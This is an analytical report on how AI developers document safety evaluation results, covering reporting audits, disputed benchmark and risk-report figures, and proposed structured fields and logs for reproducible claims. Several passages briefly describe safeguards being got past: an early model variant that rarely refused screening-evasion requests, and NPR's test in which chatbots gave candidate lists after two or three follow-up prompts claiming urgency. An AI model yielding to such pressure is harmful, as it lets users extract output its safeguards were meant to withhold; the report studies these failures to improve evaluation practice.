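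A model can change during testing. SecureBio, whose testers found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused their screening-evasion requests, received access on October 26 and reported its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI supplied new configurations on November 6 and released the model on November 17. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries after their resistance to jailbreaks worsened. He welcomes the candour and adds that the adjustment was only a partial fix. A refusal rate measured in late October could therefore describe a system that OpenAI never released. Cards would be more useful if they gave even the date of each test, which is about the simplest fact they could include.

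### An audit of 100,000 results

Two companies' cards are a small sample. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public tool that combines evaluation results with information about the models and benchmarks, and applies it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results from 30 organisations.

They found that 96.5% of results, each a combination of one model, benchmark and metric, lacked at least one basic detail needed for a rerun. These details are mainly generation settings: temperature and top-p (which control how random a model's replies are), maximum reply length, prompt template and reasoning setting. Anthropic's 94.67% would be among the incomplete results, because the section reporting it gives the reasoning setting but not the temperature, top-p or maximum length.

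A result fails if even one detail is missing, so the figure makes disclosure look worse than it is. A report that omits only the top-p value counts the same as one that gives only a percentage. Some omissions also have little effect on a rerun. For example, if a developer always uses its API's default temperature, an outsider can use the default too, provided it hasn't changed.

Where a developer and a third party had both reported on the same thing, the developers' reports filled 0.0% of these fields and the third parties' reports filled only 16.6%. Pairing the reports is fairer than comparing all developers with all third parties, because the two groups may favour different models and benchmarks.

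The 0.0% may understate what developers disclose, however. Reuel and colleagues take their data on test runs from Every Eval Ever, a community repository that can import files from several common harnesses, the programs that run tests and store the replies. These files typically contain the generation settings. But a developer's score often first appears in a PDF or blog post, and whoever adds it to the repository may copy only the score. An empty field can therefore mean that the developer never disclosed the setting, or that nobody copied it. Anthropic does disclose that Fable 5.1 ran with thinking on, so a literal zero would be too low for its card.

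The zero is more reasonable as a measure of what software can check today, because a setting stated in a paragraph on page 59 is of little use to a program that looks for it in a structured file. Developers could fix much of this by exporting the settings they already state in prose to such a file.

For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different prompts or settings can produce different scores without any error, and organisations may be more likely to retest results that already look doubtful, so the second figure doesn't mean that half of all published scores are wrong. But when the settings are missing, a reader can't tell a legitimate difference from a mistake.

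Reuel and colleagues also measured how well each benchmark's documentation covered the fields in their reporting scheme, and the median was 10.7%. The score is low partly because the scheme is ambitious, derived from 730 recommendations in 52 papers, and because it didn't exist when the benchmarks were documented. It is better evidence of how much researchers would like to know than of negligence by any particular author.

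The share of results with only one source is probably even higher for safety numbers than for the audit as a whole, though the audit is not enough to confirm this. The benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues use as examples, such as MATH and SWE-bench, mostly test mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Many people run those tests, and standard harnesses support them. A private test like Anthropic's set of harmful requests is unlikely to have a second reporter, because outsiders don't have the prompts.

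The audit paper itself contains reporting errors. Reuel and colleagues give the number of results as 101,843 in the abstract and 101,955 in the introduction, and the number of people they interviewed as 10 in one place and 12 in another. The larger figures may come from a later version of the data and extra interviews. Neither discrepancy affects the findings, but more than 40 authors with a particular interest in careful reporting missed mismatches that a simple consistency check would catch.

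## Disputes over published results and the evidence that would have settled them

Outsiders rarely dispute a published safety number because they seldom have a second measurement or the underlying data to compare it with. The documented disputes are therefore unrepresentative, and mostly concern public benchmarks, popular chatbots and Anthropic. Anthropic appears often partly because it has let an outside evaluator read its private evidence, which gives critics much more evidence to examine than they have for a developer that shares nothing.

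### A different model on the leaderboard

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, on Chatbot Arena. Users of that site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and 1417 ranked second. But the model Meta had submitted was what it called an "experimental chat version", which differed from the weights it offered for download. Users soon noticed that the Arena version wrote longer replies with far more emojis.

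Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and it denied training on test data. LMArena, which runs the site, said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, changed its rules and tested the downloadable model, which placed 32nd. The dispute would have been settled sooner if Meta had published a hash of the weights it tested, since anyone could have compared that with a hash of the download.

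*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) then described a problem that hashes would not reveal. Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 release, and LMArena let some developers publish only their best result. LMArena disputed parts of the paper, but if 27 variants are equally good, the highest of their measured scores will be about two standard errors too high on average.

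The same would happen with a safety test. The 14-point margin of error on Anthropic's suicide and self-harm test implies a standard error of about 7 points. With that much error, a developer that tested 27 equally good snapshots, each with a true rate of 60%, and published the best result would report about 74%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but an outsider could rule it out only with a log that included the unpublished runs, because each run could be perfectly documented.

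### Two scores for o3

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When OpenAI released the model in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%.

The two results did not exactly contradict each other. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone at Epoch had already pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch's test of o3-mini gave 11%, close to the lower score. The commenter didn't know how OpenAI had obtained the higher scores, but suggested it might have used extreme amounts of computing, tools, extra software around the model or a majority vote over many attempts.

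OpenAI staff later said the company had tuned the released o3 for everyday use, so it differed from the December model. Epoch added that the two tests had used different selections of problems. The model, the settings and the problems could each explain part of the 15-point gap, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much because OpenAI did not publish the settings behind the 25% score. A short file listing the model snapshot, the number of attempts per problem and the problems used would have answered most of the question.

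The number of attempts matters at least as much for safety results. A jailbreak that works 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. A developer could honestly publish either figure as the attack's success rate.

### Voting rules and the developer interface

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a test of seven AI products on questions that voters ask. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were inaccurate or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in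 four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

McQue (2026) covered IFPG's findings for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), includes Anthropic's reply. A spokesperson said that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had separately compared Claude's API and web responses and found them comparable.

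Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle, since its own suicide and self-harm test gave 60% on the API and 94% on claude.ai. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta and Google gave testers much the same answer in 2024, and that Anthropic told the testers its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot before the API. By 2026, there was good reason for testers to record the interface for every answer and for Anthropic to specify which safeguards the API lacked.

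Independent testers need evidence records as much as developers do. IFPG could settle the dispute by publishing the paired answers from its comparison, along with the model version, the system prompt and whether web search was on. "Comparable" might mean that the two interfaces had similar error rates, or that they gave the same facts in answer to the same questions. IFPG left its full methodology for a final report that would include data up to Election Day, so voters had the one-in-three figure before they voted but couldn't check it.

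Even if Claude.ai and the API gave identical answers, only Claude.ai users could see the election banner. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes this banner, which directs people with questions about registration, polling places or dates to a nonpartisan voting resource. A Claude.ai user who reads a wrong deadline may therefore also see a link to the right one. Whether the banner should affect the grade depends on how the metric is defined.

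Anthropic had published results from its own election tests in April, but they are a weaker rebuttal than they appear. One test measured whether the models followed Anthropic's election policy. On 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, which would be one failure. In another test, the two models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, and Anthropic concluded that it was consistently routing users to up-to-date information. Neither test graded whether the answers were correct, so a model could pass both and still give a third of voters the wrong deadline.

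*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, gives some independent support for IFPG's overall figure of 13.9%. It found that 29% of answers to generic English prompts were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Incomplete or unclear answers made up 16 points of that, and inaccurate and outdated answers together made up about 12 points. The two studies asked different questions, so the near match may be a coincidence, and it does not confirm the figure for Claude.

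NPR also ran its own small test, asking five chatbots to recommend candidates to three invented voters. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, including a claim that the user was "in a hurry", four gave lists to the liberal and conservative voters. None recommended candidates to the independent voter. If each pairing of chatbot and voter counts as one trial, the refusal rate fell from 100% on the first prompt to 47% (7 of 15) by the end.

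OpenAI objected that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way, and Anthropic said that Claude's lists responded to the criteria in NPR's prompts. Neither company disputed the transcripts in its reply. The companies and NPR disagree about what a refusal test should measure, and a better record of the conversations would not settle that disagreement.

### Errors in the test itself

On June 12, 2026, Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and 338 problems remained. The corrections raised models' scores. OpenAI's 25% for o3 and Epoch's 10% both came from the faulty version, though no developer had misreported anything.

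The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives enough detail to check the 42% figure. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the first three tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in the hardest tier, for a total of 147. If it added no new problems, the original set had 350, and 147 out of 350 is 42%. Few safety numbers can be checked this way because developers rarely publish the counts.

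A provenance record would not have exposed the errors in the answer key. Suppose the key lists 12 for a problem whose correct answer is 15. A model that replies 15 is marked wrong, and the log records the reply, the key and the failing grade. A program checking the log would find no error, because the grade is correct according to the key.

But the stored replies could still help people find the faulty items. If several strong models independently give 15, somebody should probably check the key. Epoch or a developer could also regrade stored replies against a corrected key without running the models again, but not if the problem statement itself has changed. Whether the key or the problem changed, the record has to identify the version of the test, or readers will compare old scores with new ones.

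Safety tests probably have similar faults that are harder to find. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, but people can disagree about whether advice on safer injection counts as harmful. Developers also keep most harmful prompts private, so far fewer people can look for mistakes.

### A missing answer counted as a "no"

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

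METR, which had tested Anthropic's models before, obtained the survey questions and a summary of what happened next. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 respondents first chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and said they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But one never answered the question directly. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a "no" and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

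METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, but removed that point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. In fact, after follow-up, 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. Readers could have spotted the error immediately from an anonymous 16-row table of each participant's first and final answers. Such a table would probably not reveal any commercial secrets.

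The table would also have shown that Anthropic rechecked only the answers that implied a higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, though it read only summaries. But rechecking only those answers can bias a result even if everyone is honest. Reviewing only the failures in a safety test would have the same effect, because the review could correct responses wrongly marked as failures but not those wrongly marked as passes.

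METR's more serious criticism was about the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance. A complete record would include this wording, but a program that checked the counts would not flag the problem.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating an important scientific field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

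### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added in private that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR put the speed-up implied by one leading indicator at 1.97.

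Describing 1.97 as less than 2 is accurate but uninformative. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubled rate of progress. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

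METR then published a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

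This estimate does not prove that the August sentence was false, because the interval includes values on both sides of 2 and by October Anthropic had newer models than the ones it had assessed in July. Anthropic's sentence was also about the effect of AI, while the 1.9 includes every cause of faster progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Applying that share to the extra 0.9 gives a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic's private text is better evidence against the August wording.

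Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the confidential details could help rival companies speed up their own work. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers unable to check either METR's judgement or Anthropic's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Full publication might not have settled the dispute, because much of the redacted evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations.

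Anthropic removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August document for METR. But the reviewers had worked only from the internal report, so they had less confidential data to disclose.

Before publication, Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The review took 24 minutes and began with a disclosure of Claude's conflict of interest. Comparing the public text with the private evidence is the right way to check a sentence like "not yet by a factor of 2", but it would reassure outsiders more if someone other than the developer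 did it.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

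Anthropic could have settled the dispute over the August wording by printing its central estimate and a range beside the sentence, without releasing any of the data behind them. METR was able to publish the 1.97 figure in November, so it was apparently not too sensitive to share by then.

### Missing cards and unsupported conclusions

Sometimes outsiders have no number to dispute because a model is released before its model card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published the first model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. In both cases, critics complained that people were using the model before its card was published. An evidence record can't help when there is no claim to attach it to, but a program could easily compare the release date with the date of the card.

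AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety practices, argued in 2025 that developers' reports on dangerous capabilities mostly failed to support their conclusions. It said companies would report that a model had scored well on a biology or cybersecurity test, then declare the model safe without explaining why those results were reassuring. METR's review of the February survey is better evidence of this problem than an outsider's reading, because METR had seen some of the private material. The review also shows that a poorly supported conclusion can still be right.

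### Which causes a record would expose

Several of the disputes have more than one cause. The table sorts them by the evidence that was missing.

| Cause | Dispute | Missing evidence | Would a provenance record expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model | Llama 4; partly o3 | Hash of the tested weights | Yes, if the released model also has a hash |
| Different settings | o3; Claude's voting answers | Attempts, interface, system prompt, tools | Yes |
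| Miscounted data | February survey | Individual answers | Yes |
| Selective reporting | Llama 4 variants | Log of all runs | Only if it covers unpublished runs |
| Faulty test items | FrontierMath | Correct problems and answers | No, but stored replies help to find errors |
| Withheld evidence | August risk report | Central estimate and range | Partly: it would show what is missing |
| Unsupported conclusion | February survey | Reasons why the result implies low risk | No |

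The causes of dispute that a record would expose are the easiest to fix. A hash, a settings file and a table of 16 answers would have removed much of the disagreement over Llama 4, o3 and the February survey, and none requires a developer to publish weights or dangerous prompts. Selective reporting is harder to deal with, because the developer has to register each run before it knows the result.

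The usual problem in these disputes was a real result with a missing or misleading description, and critics never showed that a developer had invented a number. This is a reason to make descriptions complete before building elaborate defences against fraud. But the absence of proven fabrication is weak evidence that fraud is rare, since an outsider without the raw outputs would have little chance of detecting it.

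## Defining the number: metric, test items, grader and model

To check a claim such as "the model responded appropriately 60% of the time", a program needs it in structured form, with a labelled field for each detail the sentence leaves the reader to infer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not make standardised claims of this kind about risk. Her main concern is loss of control over AI, for which there are no settled tests. A refusal rate is easier to standardise, because the developer has already decided what to count and only has to write it down.

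### What the number counts

The claim should name the property that the test measured, in words no broader than the test. Batalis points out that many people who can't name the capital of Laos would pick Vientiane from a list that also offered London, Paris and Rome. Likewise, a high score on a multiple-choice virology test shows that a model can select correct answers, which is a narrower finding than "knows virology". Software can't judge whether the claim's wording is fair, but a reader can compare it with the conclusion in the card.

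The claim also needs to state whether a higher or lower score is better. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of its capabilities. System cards report both, and a high score is good on a refusal test but bad on a test of bioweapons knowledge. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared file format for test results that includes a field for whether lower is better. It gives the example of a score of 0.31, which is favourable for toxicity but poor for coding.

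The numerator and denominator need a unit, such as replies or conversations. In Anthropic's suicide and self-harm test, a conversation passes only if every reply in it is acceptable. If each conversation had ten replies and each reply had an independent 95% chance of being acceptable, about 60% of conversations would pass (0.95 to the power of 10). The same transcripts could therefore be reported as 95% of replies or about 60% of conversations.

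Failed runs can shift a rate by several points. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 harmful requests, and the model refuses 900, complies with 50 and times out on 50. The refusal rate is 90% of all requests or 94.7% of completed ones, and the harmless rate is 95% if a timeout counts as harmless. Batzner and colleagues found a similar problem when they reran public tests of Pythia, an open language model. The official records for one reasoning test contained empty replies, which had scored zero, while the new runs produced text and scored slightly higher. On a refusal test, an empty reply could raise the score instead. The claim should therefore count refusals, safe answers, harmful answers, blocks by an outside filter, errors, timeouts and exclusions separately.

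When a test runs each prompt several times, the refusal rate can be either the share of runs refused or the share of prompts refused every time. Anthropic's coding-agent test ran 61 malicious prompts ten times each. A model that failed one run in ten on every prompt would refuse 90% of runs, but it would not refuse any prompt every time. A model that failed all ten runs on six prompts and none on the rest would also refuse 90% of runs, but it would refuse 55 prompts every time. An attacker who can retry would probably get through on any prompt with the first model, but on only six with the second.

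Categories have the same problem. If a model responds harmlessly to 99% of 900 requests in one policy area and 60% of 100 requests in another, the pooled rate is 95.1% and the average of the two areas is 79.5%. Both are reasonable summaries, so the developer has to specify in the claim which one it used.

The same metric name can refer to different calculations. Batzner and colleagues show this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For the same total error, Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if a program averages the error over tokens (the short chunks of text that models process) and 8.79 if it averages over words. "Attack success rate" is at least as ambiguous, because it can be calculated over attempts, prompts or whole sessions.

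### Which test, and which part of it

LLaMA 65B has reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The scores differ because they came from different harnesses, the software that runs the test. A test name therefore needs at least a version and the name of the harness beside it.

Even those may not be enough to reproduce the test items. Batzner and colleagues followed the same published recipe for a product-matching test but got different items, because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows. A hash of the exact list of items would have revealed the difference immediately. Such hashes would also let Anthropic show whether two cards that describe a test as "largely similar" used the same prompts.

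Large tests have parts, and a score may come from only one of them. Reuel and colleagues handle this in their Evaluation Cards with a path of five levels. A *family* is a group of related benchmarks, a *composite* is a named collection that presents several benchmarks together, a *benchmark* is one test with its own items and scoring, a *split* is a part of that test, and a *metric* is the scoring rule. They take the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" as an example and resolve it as follows:

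MATH family → Artificial Analysis → MATH-500 → advanced math → accuracy

The path shows that the score is for one split of MATH-500, as presented by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A reader of the original sentence might have assumed that it covered every problem in MATH. A score from another split or with another scoring rule would have a different path, so a program wouldn't treat the two as the same.

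Safety tests suit this treatment well. For example, each policy area and language in Anthropic's set of harmful requests could be a split with its own rate.

But a path identifies only the measurement. The 60% and 94% results for suicide and self-harm have the same model, test and metric, so they would have the same path. They differ in the product and system prompt, which need their own fields.

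### What graded the replies

A score can change when the grader changes, even if the model's replies stay the same. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) recommends disclosing the prompt and version of any language model used as a judge, or the rubric for human graders. It also recommends reporting how far humans checked the automatic grades.

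Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which guides outside researchers seeking grants, goes further by telling them to calibrate the grader against labels from human experts and report the agreement. This is good advice, but a single agreement figure can mislead. If 5% of replies are harmful, a grader that passes everything will agree with the experts 95% of the time. The claim should give the share of harmless replies that the grader wrongly flags, the share of harmful replies that it misses, and the number of replies the experts labelled.

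The same guidance warns against letting a model grade "itself or its relatives". Anthropic used a Claude model to grade Claude's political even-handedness in the Fable 5.1 card. The result could still be right, and readers can take the concern into account because Anthropic named the grader. They can't tell whether the same concern applies to the suicide and self-harm test.

### Which model, behind which safeguards

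A program may treat one model as several because sources write its name differently, for example as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Reuel and colleagues map such variants to stable identifiers. A program may also treat several models as one. Merging "gpt-4" with "gpt-4-0613" is correct only if the shorter name pointed to that version on the day of the test. A developer can avoid both errors by giving a hash of the weights.

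The claim should then state how the tested system relates to the released one. A short list of permitted answers would do:

- same weights and same safeguards
- same weights, different safeguards
- different weights
- not yet released

Meta would have had to choose "different weights" for the version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. The correct choice for the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested would have been "same weights, different safeguards".

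A safety result can become out of date after publication. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that evaluators state in advance what would make a result obsolete, such as substantial further training or a change to a component of the system. Anthropic's update to Fable 5's biology safeguards would have met the second condition, so a program could have marked the older biology results as out of date.

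A safety number needs a list of safeguards, each marked on or off, because "production safeguards" may refer to a system prompt, a classifier or both. Evaluators have often left out this information. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they described various topics, using a scale from 0 to 2. The average for access and resources, which includes whether testers faced the safeguards, was 0.35. Some newer cards do better, as the Fable 5.1 card does for the 60% figure.

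### Formats that could hold the claim

Every Eval Ever is the closest existing format to a structured claim. Each record is a text file of labelled fields about one test run, in five blocks:

- the source of the result, including whether the developer or someone else ran the test
- the model and how the tester reached it
- the generation settings
- the scores, with the type, range and direction of each metric
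- optionally, a companion file with the prompts, replies and grade for each item

The source block also records whether a result came directly from a run or a contributor copied it from a paper or leaderboard. This matters for provenance because a copied result may be backed only by a PDF. Each run gets its own identifier, so conflicting results can coexist. For example, Claude Opus 5's two refusal rates on the coding-agent test would be two records whose fields a program could compare.

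The format may be less convenient for safety tests. Batzner and colleagues included a field only if an existing framework or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary, and they expected others to be able to supply it. The format puts other details in a general section or omits them. A list of active safeguards would probably go in the general section, where two developers might describe the same safeguard in different words.

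Evaluation Cards uses these records as one of its inputs and computes four signals from them:

- *Reproducibility* flags missing settings. It requires the temperature and maximum reply length, and for tests of agents also the harness, plan and limits.
- *Reporting completeness* measures how much of a 28-field scheme the benchmark's documentation fills.
- *Provenance* shows whether the developer or another party reported the result, along with risks associated with the benchmark.
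- *Comparability* flags scores that differ by more than 5% between reports, and lists differences in setup.

These signals would need changes for safety numbers. The fields required for reproducibility don't cover the grader, so a result could pass with no grader identified. The provenance signal also covers much less than a chain back to the raw outputs would. The comparability threshold is the same regardless of the test's size. If it means five percentage points, two honestly conducted runs of a 50-conversation test with a true rate of 60% would trigger it about 60% of the time.

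*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) describes another format, which separates the test from the attempt at it. A "task problem" specifies the inputs, the permitted outputs and the metrics. A "task solution" links to the problem and supplies the model and results. In the paper's MMLU example, the problem requires each answer to be a single letter from A to D, and software can check that a solution meets this and the other requirements.

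Anthropic could use this structure so that readers don't have to go from one card to the next to find the method. It would publish the suicide and self-harm test once as a problem and each new model's result as a solution. If it changed the rubric or the simulated user, it would publish a new problem. The developer would still have to define the metric, since the MMLU example gives only the word "Accuracy". Benjelloun and colleagues also have a different aim, to let AI agents rebuild a test from its description. A successful rebuild would support the finding but wouldn't show where the original number came from.

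The other formats are mainly for human readers. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project from Evaluation Cards, condenses a model's results into a short summary. It includes rows for safety tests and outside risk assessments, and Dhar and colleagues want developers to provide a way to challenge a claim. Their sample card for OLMo 2 7B Instruct gives a score of 80.6 on the Tülu 3 Safety benchmark but lists the metric as "N.A.", so a program could do very little with the score. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the metric is missing for six of the 11 capability benchmarks. These blanks are partly a finding, because Dhar and colleagues wanted to see what they could recover from existing reports.

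Audit Cards covers the circumstances of a test, including the evaluators' expertise, their access, who paid them and whether anyone reviewed the work. It also covers justifications, assumptions and limitations. Most of this is hard to put into a field that software can test, except the safeguards and the evaluator's relationship to the developer. STREAM, a reporting standard focused on chemical and biological tests, has a three-page template and worked examples. These would help a developer describe such a test clearly, and the developer could copy many of the same facts into a structured claim.

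### What the institutes and Anthropic ask for

The Canadian guidance is part of a series from an international network of government bodies that test AI. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute wants evaluators to state, at a minimum, the test's intent and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. Another post in the series, from Singapore's institute, covers testing a whole AI system rather than a model. UK AISI, the British government's institute, says the Singapore post recommends tests that mirror how people interact with the complete system.

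Anthropic's November guidance starts from the quality of the test. According to Anthropic, a claim that a model is safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on a set of tests somebody built, and the claim is only as sound as those tests. This approach complements the Canadian list, because an evaluator could disclose everything on the list about a poor test, or a developer could run an excellent test and publish only a percentage.

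Anthropic's wellbeing guidance is the more specific of its two documents on what to report, and it applies directly to the 60% figure. It calls for an explicit definition of a pass, which Anthropic gives for that figure. It also advises researchers to test a consumer chatbot through the chatbot rather than the API, and Anthropic's card gives results for both. But Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests, and the margin on its own figure is consistent with only about 50 conversations. The 100 is a rough guide, and a test for a system card may have tighter deadlines than grant-funded research.

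The two also differ on openness. Anthropic asks grant applicants to release enough code and data for others to reproduce their results. The Canadian institute recommends maximum transparency by default, but would withhold dangerous material, jailbreak methods and a large share of any test set that could end up in training data. A developer could follow the Canadian advice and still complete every field above, because no field requires the text of a prompt.

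### Mandatory fields and empty forms

A format that requires less information can collect more records, but many of them will be incomplete. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have not widely adopted documentation they have to fill in by hand, so Evaluation Cards draws on existing sources and accepts gaps. Every Eval Ever does the same. On average across its 31 source formats, 100% of results include the model's name, 77% include an identifier for the metric, 30% include the sample size behind the uncertainty and 23% include the temperature. Requiring a temperature would have excluded most of the project's records.

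That leniency makes sense for people compiling other people's results, since they can't supply a setting that the original report left out. A developer documenting its own test doesn't need it, because it chose the model, the grader and the settings. But copying them into a form for hundreds of numbers is a lot of work.

The harness can copy most of the values, since it already has the counts and settings. Dhar and colleagues suggest tools that draft fields from technical documentation for the author to review, and Benjelloun and colleagues had a language model write structured descriptions from five benchmark papers. Extracting values from documents is useful for old results, but exporting them from the harness is safer for new ones, given that GPT-4o invented hardware details when researchers at NeurIPS asked it to improve checklist answers. Employees would still have to write which property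 was measured and how the tested model relates to the released system.

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation. A short list of mandatory fields, plus free text for intent, limitations and anything unusual about the test, reduces that risk. The fields below are the ones software would need to check a claim against its evidence.

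| Mandatory field | What software can't do without it | Available for the 60% figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Printed value, rounding and location in the card | Match the sentence to the record | Partly: value and location |
| Metric rule and unit | Recompute the rate | Yes |
| Count for each outcome, including errors and exclusions | Recompute the rate | No |
| Rule for combining repeats and categories | Recompute an overall rate | No |
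| Test version, split and hash of the items | Tell whether two results used the same test | No |
| Grader's version and prompt or rubric | Detect a change of grader | No |
| Hash of the tested snapshot and its relation to the release | Match the result to a model | Partly: "final snapshot" |
| System prompt and safeguards in force | Distinguish the 60% from the 94% | Yes |

The table omits the grader's measured accuracy because software can recompute a rate without it. But readers need it to interpret the rate, so developers should have to enter either the grader's error rates or "not measured". If they can't give a value for a mandatory field, they should have to enter "withheld", "not recorded" or "not applicable".

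The fields also need strict formats, because someone in a hurry will enter whatever the form accepts. The snapshot field should accept only a hash, not a description such as "final snapshot", and the outcome counts should be whole numbers that add up to the total. Every Eval Ever already checks required fields, data types and permitted values before accepting a record, so a developer could add these rules without building a new system.

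## Recording the run environment and the raw outputs

Most of the mandatory fields are easy to fill in during a test and hard to fill in later. An employee who writes up a result a week later may not remember which system prompt was in use or how many conversations timed out. The harness has this information during the run, so it can write it all to a log, and the evidence record can point to that log.

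Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log for every test by default, including tests that stop with an error.

### What an Inspect log contains

UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields in an Inspect log. The header records the run's test name and version, code, package versions, model, generation settings, graders, and start and finish times. It also gives the results, including how many items Inspect planned to run and how many it completed. The log then has an entry for each attempt at each item, with the prompt, the expected answer, every message and tool call, the scores and any errors.

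For Anthropic's suicide and self-harm test, each log entry would contain a whole conversation and its grade, so anyone with the log could count how many conversations passed. The log's header can also list models in supporting roles. For this test, it would list Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated user, along with the grader, which Anthropic's card omits.

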